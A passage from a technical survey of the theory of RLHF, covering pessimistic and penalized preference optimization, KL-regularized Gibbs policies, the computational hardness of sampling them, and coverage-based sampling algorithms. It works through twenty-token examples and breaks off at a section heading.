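Pessimism can still be hard when there are exponentially many responses. A convex set helps a solver only if the solver can search it. Standard methods do this by repeatedly finding the response with the largest ⟨θ, φ⟩ as θ changes, which is the action-optimization oracle from the section on least squares. With features for all pairs of tokens, that oracle must solve maximum cut. As the number of labels grows, the penalty vanishes and the pessimistic problem becomes ordinary reward maximization. So for linear rewards, pessimism is tractable whenever the action-optimization oracle is, but optimism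 may still be intractable.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest using heuristics from offline reinforcement learning instead, or a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model.

Zhan and colleagues instead relax FREEHAND by removing the constraint on the reward function and subtracting a multiple λ of the log-likelihood from the objective. The relaxed problem is

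max_π min_r { E_π[r] − E_μ[r] − λ · ℓ(r) },

where r now ranges over the whole class. They propose to solve it by gradient ascent on the policy and gradient descent on the reward model. Each step needs a response from the current policy, a response from the baseline and a comparison from the data. If the policy is a language model, all three are easy to get. No named solver remains, but the procedure still has to find a good solution to a game between two neural networks, and gradient steps can cycle without settling. Zhan and colleagues give no guarantee for this version.

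The penalty and the constraint aren't equivalent for general reward classes. Take a fixed policy and three reward functions that give it scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and whose log-likelihoods are 0, 5 and 8 below the best. With a slack of 6, the lowest score in the confidence set is 0.6. No penalty weight λ selects the function with that score, because λ would have to be at most 0.08 to select it over the function that scores 1, and at least 0.2 to select it over the one that scores 0. For a convex reward class, gaps like this don't arise.

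Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid the question of equivalence by analyzing a penalized objective directly. With w as the weight on the score and L(r) as the average negative log-likelihood, their policy solves

max_π min_r { w · (E_π[r] − E_μ[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) }.

A reward function can make the target look worse than it is only if it gets some reward gaps wrong. If its typical error on the data is e, it lowers the target's score by at most C·e, while its loss L rises roughly in proportion to e². The drop in score can therefore outweigh the rise in loss only when e is small. When w and β both shrink as 1/√n, the resulting harm is small enough that the shortfall also shrinks as 1/√n.

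The theorem covers nonconvex reward classes, such as neural networks with bounded weights, provided that the class contains the true reward function and the solver finds the exact max-min policy. Its bound on the number of labels grows with (C² + 1)²(1 + e^R)⁴, where R is the largest reward, while FREEHAND's grows with C²κ². For reward B, this makes the theorem's bound about 90 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner who knew C could reduce the dependence on C to C² by choosing w in proportion to 1/C, but C depends on the unknown reward.

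### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

The nested search disappears if the learner may choose the reward function first. For a fixed r, the best policy is the Gibbs policy π_r, and the largest value of E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) on a prompt x is β log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of a baseline response y leaves

β log Z(x) − r(x,y) = −β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The whole problem then becomes a single minimization over policies:

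DPO loss + wβ · E_{y∼μ}[−log π(y|x)].

The added term is the usual loss for supervised training on example answers, which here are the preferred responses in the data. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). DPO already computes the probabilities of these responses, so the new term takes almost no extra computation. The only oracle RPO needs is a minimizer for the combined loss. It needs no confidence set and no samples from the current policy.

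They illustrate the effect with three responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy never returns b, so the policy may put half its probability on c, which appears in no comparison. Its average reward is then 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model. The supervised term moves all the probability to a. They argue that the KL weight in DPO doesn't have this effect because it changes how strongly each comparison moves the policy, not the direction.

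The exchange is valid if the reward class is compact and the objective is "convex-like" on it, meaning that for any weighted average of two reward functions' objective values, some function in the class has a value no higher than that average under every policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy both conditions. Networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the average of two networks usually takes a network twice as wide. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the neural networks that Liu and colleagues train, although the version for the problem before the exchange does, if that problem can be solved.

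With linear rewards, the combined loss is convex in θ, but its supervised term contains log Z, which cancels in plain DPO. The gradient of log Z is an average over the Gibbs policy, so minimizing the loss requires samples from that policy. As with plain DPO, using a language model avoids the sampling problem but makes the fit non-convex.

The experiments are encouraging but small. GPT-4 compared responses to 150 held-out prompts for each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, and preferred RPO's to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result rules out a tie.

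### When the exchange changes the answer

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show how much the order can matter when the class isn't convex. Their setting is offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. In one example there are two actions, x and y, and the confidence set contains only two functions:

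| Function | Reward of x | Reward of y |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest worst-case reward chooses x, which earns at least 0.49. A learner that first picks the function with the lowest maximum reward selects f₂, whose maximum is 0.51, and then chooses f₂'s best action, y. Choosing y earns 1 less than the best action if f₁ is true, while choosing x earns only 0.02 less if f₂ is true.

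A KL penalty reduces this loss. With β = 0.05 and a uniform reference model, the exchanged version picks y only 60% of the time, and its loss under f₁ falls from 1 to about 0.57. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that regularization limits the loss for both orders, even if the class is not convex. For a one-step problem, the loss is at most 3(1 + 4/β)(1 + 1/β) times the confidence set's largest average error on the optimal policy's actions. At β = 0.05 that factor is about 5,100, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most about 0.00002. The example suggests that the bound is often far too high. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes rewards, which removes the uncertainty about constant shifts that comparisons leave.

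### Milder routes

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the max-min order and replace the single hard search by many rounds. If a whole response counts as one action, a round of their algorithm, OPAC, works like this:

1. Find the reward function that minimizes the current policy's score relative to the data, plus a multiple of the fitting loss.
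2. Multiply the policy's probability of each response by an exponential in that reward, and normalize.

The final policy picks one of the K policies from these rounds at random. Because OPAC averages over policies, it doesn't need a convex reward class. The error from stopping after K rounds shrinks as 1/√K, so one round per data point is enough to match the statistical error. Ren and Xie prove this for numerical scores of whole responses and extend it to comparisons by replacing the squared loss with the logistic loss.

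The oracle in step 1 is a likelihood fit with one extra linear term, which is much closer to ordinary training than FREEHAND's last line. But after several rounds, the policy in step 2 is a Gibbs policy for the sum of all the rewards so far, and the learner has to sample from it. Treating each token as an action makes sampling easy, because the learner only normalizes over the vocabulary. The algorithm must then also fit a critic, a function that predicts future reward from a partial response. The critic's loss subtracts the smallest loss achievable in its function class, so fitting it again requires nested optimization. For neural classes, the guarantee again assumes an exact solution in every round.

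Checking a policy is easier than searching for one. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing a minimum for another. They fit linear rewards by maximum likelihood and use the ellipsoid of rewards that fit the data to bound the error in a given policy's estimated average reward. The check needs only the policy's average feature vector, which a developer can estimate from samples, and it remains valid even if the policy depends on the data. They warn that the bound doesn't automatically apply to a neural reward model whose layers all train together.

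The policy comes from applying the policy improvement oracle of Xiong and colleagues to combinations of the fitted rewards. Latham and Moharrami consider this oracle reasonable to assume for a finite list of candidate responses, but a substantial assumption for unrestricted language generation.

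## Is KL-regularized policy optimization a subroutine or the whole problem?

The policy improvement oracle of Xiong and colleagues must compute the Gibbs policy π_r for any reward function r. The difficulty depends on what "compute" means and on how far the policy must move from the reference model. If computing π_r means producing responses, and β is small enough to favor responses the reference model almost never gives, this one step can be as hard as any search problem whose solutions are quick to check.

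### Four readings of "compute"

A solver that computes the Gibbs policy might return any of four things:

| Reading | What the solver returns | Where an algorithm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized weights | π_ref(y\|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) for a given y | Comparing two responses; DPO over Gibbs policies of linear rewards |
| Exact probabilities | π_r(y\|x) for a given y | The supervised term in RPO; finding the best possible value of the objective |
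| Samples | A response drawn from π_r | Collecting new comparisons; answering users |
| A compact network | A language model whose output distribution is π_r | Answering users at ordinary speed |

The first reading takes one run of the reference model and one run of the reward model, so it hides no computational difficulty. The second is much stronger because it gives a response's exact probability, and dividing the response's weight by that probability gives the normalizing constant Z(x). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the objective's maximum on a prompt is β log Z(x). The fourth reading implies the other three, since a language model can both generate responses and compute their probabilities by multiplying token probabilities.

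Theorems that assume the same oracle can need different readings of it. The offline guarantee of Xiong and colleagues only describes a distribution, so it holds even if nobody can draw a response from that distribution. Their algorithm for collecting new comparisons must be able to sample, because it draws responses from the latest policy in every batch. The strong sampling oracle of Foster and colleagues is the third reading, restricted to linear rewards. DPO on a class of language models assumes that the class already contains a network of the fourth kind.

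The oracle must also accept rewards that no fitting procedure would return. In one offline version, Xiong and colleagues subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward before calling the oracle. The penalty is the length of a vector, so the penalized reward isn't linear even if the fitted one is, and a solver that relies on linearity no longer works.

### A sampler would solve satisfiability

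Take a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and let a response be a string of n bits that assigns a value to each variable. The reference model is uniform, the reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and β = 1/n. The reward can be computed by checking the assignment against the formula, so the unnormalized weights are easy to compute.

The Gibbs policy multiplies the weight of each satisfying assignment by eⁿ and leaves the others unchanged. There are fewer than 2ⁿ non-satisfying assignments, so one satisfying assignment outweighs all of them together by a factor of more than (e/2)ⁿ. If the formula is satisfiable, a draw from the Gibbs policy satisfies it with probability at least 1 − (2/e)ⁿ. We can draw a few responses and check each one, and if none satisfies the formula, we can be nearly certain that it is unsatisfiable. Satisfiability is NP-complete,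 so a polynomial-time sampler would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

Exact probabilities are at least as hard to compute. If the formula has s solutions, then

Z = 1 + s(eⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ,

so anyone who knows Z can work out s. Counting solutions is #P-hard, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one. Even a rough estimate of Z would settle satisfiability, because Z is 1 without a solution and more than (e/2)ⁿ with one.

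Reward A in the twenty-token problem has the same form, with a single solution. At β = 0.05, the hidden string's weight grows by a factor of about 485 million, while the weights of the other 1,048,575 strings stay the same. The hidden string's probability is then about 0.998, and Z is about 464. A second solution would raise Z to about 926.

The difficulty can also come from the reference model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a language model that writes n random bits and checks whether they satisfy a formula. If they do, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. Each step takes polynomial time, but the probability that the model stops right after the n bits is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. With a reward of 1 for stopping there and β = 1/n, the arithmetic is the same as above, although the reward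 depends only on the length of the response. Pachet and Roy stress that this is a worst case and that real language models often come close to a requested length or meter.

Both arguments assume that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound without this assumption, for algorithms that can only draw responses from the reference model and look up rewards one at a time. In its example with 20-bit strings, ten secret strings have reward 1, all others have reward 0, and β is about 0.07. An algorithm that always comes within 0.009 of the best value must look up more than 26,000 rewards. With fewer lookups, it usually finds only zeros and can't distinguish the problem from one in which every reward is 0.

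All these constructions need a small β. If we keep β at 0.05 but lengthen the strings of reward A to 40 tokens, the hidden string's Gibbs probability falls to about 0.0004. The reference model is then within 0.00003 of the best possible value, so finding the string gains almost nothing. In general, a response with probability p under the reference model gets substantial weight only if β is below about 1/log(1/p). The hard cases still matter, because a developer who wants responses that the reference model seldom produces has to choose a β in that range.

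### Rewards that split into parts

Under reward B with β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy chooses each token independently (see the section on maximum likelihood). Z is therefore ((1 + e)/2)^20, or about 243,000, and all four readings are easy.

The answer depends on the reference model as well as the reward. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) contrasts distributions that choose each token independently with autoregressive ones, which condition each token on all earlier tokens. If tokens are independent, it is easy to compute probabilities such as that of a text ending in the word "love", but the distribution is a poor language model. For autoregressive models, even that probability is intractable in general.

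There is a useful case in between. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes that the reference model chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, and that the reward is a sum over neighboring pairs. Let P(i,j) be the probability that token j follows token i, and r(i,j) the reward for that pair. The calculation starts at the end of the response, where h(i) = 1 for every possible last token i, and works backward:

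h_t(i) = Σ_j P(i,j) · exp(r(i,j)/β) · h_{t+1}(j).

Here h_t(i) is the total weight of all continuations after token i at position t. After token i, the Gibbs policy therefore chooses j with probability P(i,j) · exp(r(i,j)/β) · h_{t+1}(j)/h_t(i). Computing h for 20 binary tokens takes 19 multiplications by a 2 × 2 matrix.

The method becomes impractical as the model's memory grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a memory of two tokens, h already has 2.5 billion entries per position. A modern language model can use the whole preceding text, and Pachet and Roy point out that, in general, no table of bounded size can then summarize the past.

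### Optimizing is approximate sampling

A developer may need only a policy that scores well on the objective, rather than the exact Gibbs policy. By the identity in the first section, a policy's regret is β · KL(π ‖ π_r), so improving its score also brings it closer to the Gibbs policy in KL divergence. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore treat KL-regularized optimization and approximate sampling as equivalent.

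A solver that finds only an approximate optimum can still be used to solve satisfiability. If the formula has a solution, the best value is more than β log((e/2)ⁿ) = 1 − log 2, or about 0.307, for every n. If the solver returns a policy that we can sample from and whose value is within 0.2 of the best, that value is above 0.1. The KL penalty can only lower the value, so the policy's expected reward is also above 0.1, and each draw satisfies the formula with probability greater than 0.1.

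Under the identity, losing diversity adds less regret, because the divergence averages over π's own responses. Suppose two strings have reward 1, the Gibbs policy splits almost all its probability evenly between them, and a trained policy always returns the first. At β = 0.05 the trained policy's regret is only about β log 2, or 0.035, so it is nearly optimal by this measure despite never returning the second string.

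The offline analysis of Xiong and colleagues can tolerate an imperfect solver. With the penalized reward, the output policy's shortfall has three parts:

- The amount by which the penalized reward understates the target policy's reward.
- The amount by which it overstates the output policy's reward, which with high probability is at most zero for every policy.
- The difference between the two policies' values under the penalized reward, which can't exceed the solver's regret.

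A solver that misses the optimum by 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.01 to the bound. The theorem still applies when the oracle is imperfect, as long as its error is known.

### The network may not exist

Any distribution over strings can be written as a sequence of next-token probabilities. For the Gibbs policy, Rohatgi and colleagues give the formula

π_r(a | prefix) = π_ref(a | prefix) · V(prefix, a)/V(prefix),

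where V(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of that prefix. If we could evaluate V, sampling would be as easy as ordinary text generation. Under reward A, V is about 926 for the correct first token and 1 for the wrong one, so the Gibbs policy gets the first token right 99.9% of the time. But only someone who already knows the hidden string can compute these values. In the satisfiability problem, V reveals how many solutions begin with a given prefix.

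More generally, *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that a standard autoregressive model can't represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more than polynomial time to compute, because the model spends only polynomial time on each token. More training doesn't help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the sequence. So unless NP-hard problems are much easier than theorists believe, no language model of reasonable size can follow the Gibbs policy for every formula it might be given as a prompt.

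Together, a reference model and a reward model can score any response up to the constant Z. Lin and colleagues discuss such models, called energy-based models, which can represent more distributions than autoregressive models but lack efficient sampling. Foster and colleagues point to this gap between scoring and sampling when they warn that a Gibbs policy may have no explicit autoregressive form, even if the reference model has one and the reward is linear.

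For a single prompt, the network may be tiny but hard to find. For reward A, it only has to store 20 bits. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar problem, where the optimal policy has an explicit formula once the learner knows a hidden string and one more bit. A learner that can run the reference model from any prefix it chooses can find the string, and then needs only one reward query. Without that access, the problem can remain exponentially hard. A definition of the policy improvement oracle should therefore specify both which rewards the oracle accepts and how the solver may use the reference model.

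### A whole learning algorithm as the oracle

Some reductions call an entire reinforcement-learning algorithm as a subroutine. For example, the Preference-to-Reward Interface of Wang and colleagues supplies rewards to an existing algorithm. It compares every response y with one fixed response y₀, and needs a new label only if two reward functions r in its confidence set give values of r(y) − r(y₀) that differ by at least 2ε₀.

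The rewards from this procedure are slightly wrong, so the wrapped algorithm has to tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best, with the same number of samples, when every reward may be off by up to g(ε). They set ε₀ to half of g(ε).

They consider this condition mild, and for many algorithms it is. Algorithms for tabular problems with H steps tolerate errors of order ε/H, and many algorithms for linear problems tolerate ε divided by a polynomial in H and the number of features. An exact policy improvement oracle also meets the condition. If no reward changes by more than g, no policy's value changes by more than g, so the best policy for the wrong rewards is at most 2g worse than the best policy for the true ones.

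For other algorithms, Wang and colleagues offer a conversion that makes any algorithm with C samples robust to errors of order 1/C, but it can require many labels. Their bound on the label count grows as d²/(α² · g(ε)²), where α is the smallest slope of σ, g(ε) is the tolerated error, and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can reveal disagreements within the reward class. With g(ε) = 1/C, the bound grows as C², so the label count depends on the sample count after all. For d = 20 and rewards in [0,1], ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 4 million labels for an algorithm that tolerates errors of 0.05, and about a trillion for one that uses 10,000 samples and tolerates errors of 1/10,000.

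Robustness also does not affect how the wrapped algorithm finds good responses. Under reward A, even an algorithm given exact numerical rewards would have to try about half a million strings on average to find the right one. The reduction preserves this sample count.

### Does practice fill the gap?

The main defense of the oracle is that developers routinely approximate it. Xiong and colleagues replace it with DPO or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which generates responses and adjusts the model's weights to favor those with a higher penalized reward. Another substitute is to select among responses from the reference model. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that there is no direct way to sample exactly from the Gibbs policy beyond one token at a time, and describes a method that draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional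 to exp(r/β). All these methods depend on good responses appearing during generation or in the data.

Xiong and colleagues also propose lowering β in stages, using rejection sampling to move between stages and training a network at each one. For reward A at β = 0.05, their recipe gives 21 stages with an acceptance rate of about 39% at each, but nearly every accepted response has reward 0. If the hidden string never appears, each network learns nothing new, and the final policy is the reference model.

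*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general obstacle for PPO and similar methods that follow the gradient of the objective. When likely responses under the starting policy have nearly equal rewards, the gradient is close to zero. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The paper proves that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time of at least order 1/(variance)^(1/3), where the variance is that of the reward across responses from the starting policy. The theorem covers any autoregressive model and assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

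In the twenty-token problem, the variance is 0.0125 under reward B and about 0.000001 under reward A. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 4 for B and 100 for A, and for A it doubles with every three additional tokens. Exact gradients also make the method look better than it is, because they average over every possible response. A batch of 1,000 responses from the reference model misses the hidden string 99.9% of the time.

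A flat landscape can mean that there is little to gain, rather than that the optimizer has failed. This happens when the differences between rewards are small compared with β, so the Gibbs policy is close to the reference model. Under reward A, however, the variance is tiny but the reference model falls 0.307 short of the best value. Under reward B, it falls only 0.12 short, yet the gradient is much larger.

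Razin and colleagues tested the role of reward variance by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model with each of six reward models, all normalized to the same scale. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but gave different responses similar rewards, with a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of responses from the starting policy. The true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Across the six models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first-epoch gain in the reward used for training, and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward.

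The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training carries out the oracle's task, although it comes from only six models, and Razin and colleagues built the perfectly accurate one to have low variance. An exact solver's output depends only on the reward, the reference model and β, whereas the output of a few epochs of training also depends on how fast the policy can move under that reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but with longer training the imperfect models' gains leveled off sooner.

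A developer could try to measure how far a trained policy is from the Gibbs policy by computing β log Z − J(π). The obvious estimate of Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model. Under reward A, 1,000 such responses will almost certainly all have reward 0, which gives an estimate of 1. A policy identical to the reference model would then appear to have no regret, when its true regret is 0.307.

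## How much computation does a sampling oracle hide?

Sampling from the Gibbs policy, like estimating Z, can be hard because the responses that matter may almost never appear. Foster and colleagues measure this difficulty by keeping one count of the responses a learner draws and another of those it asks someone to score.

The policy class consists of the Gibbs policies of linear rewards, with one policy π_θ for each weight vector θ in a given set. The weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while the strong oracle can sample from any π_θ. The learner doesn't know the features φ(x,y) in advance, but each call to either oracle returns a response along with its features.

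The weak oracle hides very little computation, since a language model only has to generate text to implement it. The strong oracle can hide much more, because with suitable features a few calls to it could solve an NP-hard problem (see the satisfiability argument in the previous section).

### The price of a strong call

Rejection sampling can replace one strong call with many weak ones. In the twenty-token problem, where the highest reward is 1, the sampler draws a string y from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − 1)/β), and otherwise draws again. The strings it keeps follow the Gibbs policy exactly, and the average number of draws per kept string is the Gibbs policy's coverage coefficient, C_cov.

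Under reward A with β = 0.05, the sampler always keeps the hidden string when it draws it, and keeps any other string it draws with probability about two in a billion. It needs about 1.05 million draws on average, roughly as many as there are strings. Under reward B, it keeps a string with k ones with probability e^(k−20) and needs about 1,994 draws on average.

These figures assume that we know the highest reward. The general-purpose sampler of Foster and colleagues estimates Z from reference responses instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an exact sample after at most about 32 · C_cov · log(4/δ) draws, which is about 190 times C_cov for δ = 0.01. The sampler also needs an upper bound on C_cov, and if that bound is too low, it can fail without warning. If we set the bound to 250 under reward A, the sampler will almost certainly draw only strings with reward 0, estimate Z as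 1, and return one of those strings.

An approximate sample can take fewer draws than an exact one. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* gives a bound for the method, mentioned in the previous section, that picks one of N reference responses. Under reward B, about 450 draws are enough to bring the KL divergence from the Gibbs policy to the method's output below 0.1. Under reward A, the bound guarantees this only with about 10 million draws, so it shows no saving. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one that determines regret. The paper also uses smaller models to generate the candidates, which reduces the computation per draw, but every response the large model can produce must then be possible under at least one small model.

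### One hidden response

Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid paying for coverage. Suppose rewards lie in [0,1], there are Y possible responses, and an algorithm comes within 1/4 of the best value with probability at least 3/4 on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most C. Then it either requests at least Y/8 scores, which is close to scoring everything, or makes at least on the order of

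min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

sampling calls, where d is the number of features. This holds even with the strong oracle and a single prompt.

The second term appears because coverage can't exceed e^(1/β) when rewards lie in [0,1]. The third term weakens the theorem when there are few features. At β = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000, and the third reaches that value only at 8,000 features, or 1/β³ in general. With 4,000 features the theorem guarantees only about 148 calls, ignoring constants, and with 20 features it guarantees nothing useful.

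The proof uses a reference model that nearly always returns the same null response. With a small probability p, it returns a hidden response y⋆, the only response with reward 1. The features of y⋆ are a random unit vector θ⋆, and every other response has zero features. A learner that knew θ⋆ could call the strong oracle with θ = θ⋆ and would probably receive y⋆ at once, but a learner can find out θ⋆ only by seeing y⋆.

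The learner can draw from the reference model about 1/p times, which is roughly the coverage coefficient, or it can guess directions. A guess θ multiplies the weight of y⋆ by exp(⟨θ,θ⋆⟩/β), which is at most e unless ⟨θ,θ⋆⟩ exceeds β. Two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the probability that a random guess achieves this is at most e^(−β²d/2). Until one does, every answer is the null response, which doesn't help the learner choose its next guess. With too few calls, the learner's final policy is usually independent of y⋆ and therefore gives y⋆ little probability.

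Guessing directions at random works well when there are few features. With d = 20, β = 0.05 and p = 1/22,000, about 1% of random directions are close enough to θ⋆ to give y⋆ at least half the probability. A learner with the strong oracle finds y⋆ in fewer than 200 calls on average, while a learner with the weak oracle needs about 22,000.

The theorem is about computation, since with unlimited computing time XPO needs a number of labels that doesn't depend on coverage at all.

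### SpannerSampling

SpannerSampling needs few labels, and coverage affects only the number of samples it draws. It uses only the weak oracle and works in two phases.

For each prompt, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and computes the difference z between the feature vectors in each pair. It keeps a matrix Σ, the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs scored so far plus a small multiple of the identity. It requests scores for a new pair only if √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) exceeds a threshold ν, which means that z points in a direction the earlier scored pairs cover poorly. After scoring one pair, it moves on to the next prompt.

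Each scored pair increases log det Σ by at least log(1 + ν²), and log det Σ can grow by only about d in total, up to a logarithmic factor. So the algorithm scores at most about d/ν² pairs, however many it draws. It still has to draw many, because a kind of response that makes up 10% of the optimal policy's output may make up only 10%/C_cov of the reference model's.

**Exploring with a truncated reward.** In each round of the second phase, the algorithm does the following:

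1. Fit θ by least squares to all score differences so far.
2. Draw a comparison response y₂ from the reference model.
3. Give every other response y the reward ⟨θ, φ(y) − φ(y₂)⟩ if the scored pairs cover that direction well, and 0 if they don't.
4. Use rejection sampling to draw y₁ from the Gibbs policy for this truncated reward.
5. Request scores for both responses and add them to the data.

The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all rounds.

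Step 3 limits how many draws rejection sampling needs. A fitted reward can be far too high for a rare response unlike any scored so far, and sampling from the Gibbs policy for that reward could then require many more than C_cov draws. The algorithm sets ν so that, with high probability, the fitted reward gap in any well-covered direction is within β of the true gap. The exponent r/β is then off by at most 1, and the response's weight by at most a factor of e. Rejection sampling therefore needs on the order of C_cov draws for most prompts, even though θ is only an estimate.

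To come within ε of the best value when ε ≤ β and rewards lie in [0,1], SpannerSampling needs, up to logarithmic factors,

labels: d²/(βε), sampling calls: C_cov · labels²/β².

Only the second bound contains C_cov. If the labels are comparisons instead of scores, step 1 requires a logistic fit, and the label bound in general grows by a factor exponential in the range of the rewards.

The table compares this with two other algorithms. Online DPO repeatedly minimizes the DPO loss and collects new labels on responses from its latest policy.

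| Algorithm | Label count | Sampling calls |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can be as large as C_cov | Two strong calls per round |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Two strong calls per round, plus a search that this count omits |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(βε) | C_cov times a polynomial, all weak |

XPO's omitted search is a serious gap, because another theorem of Foster and colleagues implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out the search in this setting under a standard complexity assumption.

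SpannerSampling's bound is not yet practical. For reward B with 20 features and ε = β = 0.05, the bound is about 160,000 labels and 2 × 10¹⁶ sampling calls, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though there are only a million possible strings. With 100 tokens and 100 features, it rises to about 10²⁰ calls, which is fewer than the 10³⁰ strings that enumeration would have to list. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be reduced.

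The sampling also continues after training. The algorithm returns a rejection sampler, so each answer to a user takes on the order of C_cov draws from the reference model. A developer could instead train an ordinary network on the accepted responses, but that network would have to be able to represent the policy.

### What the count of calls leaves out

One objection to this framework is that each call returns a response's features without counting the computation a real system needs to produce them. The calls also never return the response's probability, though a real language model can compute the probability of anything it writes.

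Computing the features mostly adds a constant factor to the computation. Foster and colleagues have in mind a language model with all layers frozen except the last, so the features are activations the model has already computed while generating the response. If the features come from a separate reward model, each draw needs one more network run. The remaining work is least squares, inverting Σ and computing inner products. With 4,000 features, checking whether a pair is informative takes about 16 million multiplications, far fewer than a model with billions of weights needs to generate one token.

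The missing probabilities matter more. Foster and colleagues reply that DPO needs only the change in the ratio π_θ/π_ref from one response to another, that feature differences determine this change, and that their algorithms use nothing else. They hide the probabilities to simplify the lower bound. For more general policies, they suggest an oracle that returns each response's log-probability, but warn that lower bounds may then be harder to prove. They also expect that efficient algorithms may need another oracle to minimize the DPO loss.

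The hidden-response problem justifies the warning. Suppose the strong oracle also reports the exact probability of the response it returns. It will usually return the null response, whose probability under π_θ depends on ⟨θ,θ⋆⟩. The learner gets p from one call with θ = 0 and θ⋆ from one call along each of the d coordinate axes, and can then sample y⋆ directly. For β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, this takes about 125,000 calls, while the original framework requires on the order of 70 billion.

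Probabilities don't help a learner with the weak oracle in this way. They reveal p but nothing about y⋆ or θ⋆, so the learner still needs about 1/p draws. Language models provide the weak oracle, so the argument for spending computation on coverage still holds, despite the objection, in the setting that matters most.

### Sampling one token at a time

Rejection sampling discards a whole response even if only its last token is bad. This is wasteful under reward B, because the Gibbs policy sets each token to 1 independently with probability 0.73. A program that samples each token with that probability draws only 20 tokens, while rejection sampling draws about 1,994 strings, or 40,000 tokens.

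The two methods depend on different kinds of coverage. Sequence-level coverage, C_cov, is the largest ratio between the Gibbs policy's probability of a complete response and the reference model's. Token-level coverage is the largest such ratio for the next token, over all prefixes. Under reward B, the token-level ratio is 0.73/0.5, or about 1.46, so rejecting single tokens takes about 1.46 draws per position, or about 29 for all 20 positions. Multiplying the 20 ratios gives the earlier figure of 1,994.

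Token-level coverage is also small under reward A. The Gibbs policy gives each correct token a probability close to 1 and the reference model gives it 1/2, so the ratio is about 2 at every step and about 2²⁰ for the whole string. A program with the right next-token probabilities would need at most about 40 draws. These probabilities follow from a simple formula under reward B, but under reward A they are as hard to find as the hidden string, so low token-level coverage doesn't make sampling easy unless something else provides them.

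An efficient oracle for sampling whole responses doesn't imply an efficient oracle for sampling each next token. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) recall a counterexample in which a text consists of a large number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can choose the primes first, multiply them, and print the product before the primes. A model that generates tokens from left to right and remembers only those tokens must print the product first and then factor it. Private memory would help, and Arnon and colleagues show how to remove k bits of it by making the sampler about 2^k times as large.

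Foster and colleagues do have an algorithm whose number of sampling calls is polynomial in the token-level coverage coefficient instead of C_cov. It starts new responses from chosen prefixes and learns the next-token policy for the last position first, then works backward. It needs polynomially many labels. Each step can also be a longer piece of text than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

The algorithm also assumes that the logarithm of the optimal next-token ratio is linear in known features of the prefix and the token, up to a shift that depends only on the prefix. Reward B satisfies this assumption with a single feature, the value of the new token. Linear rewards on whole responses don't guarantee it. Under reward A, a short list of features can satisfy it only if the features already distinguish the correct next token from the wrong one.

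Token-level coverage is also hard to check in a real model, because its definition takes a maximum over every possible prefix. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) calls this maximum extremely large and essentially impossible to compute in its experiments. It uses an average-case substitute, the KL divergence of the target policy from the reference model divided by the number of tokens. In the twenty-token problem, this is about 0.11 under reward B and 0.69 under reward A. The substitute measures how much the policy has to change at a typical step, but it does not measure how hard it is to find the right change.

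### Guidance that is slightly wrong

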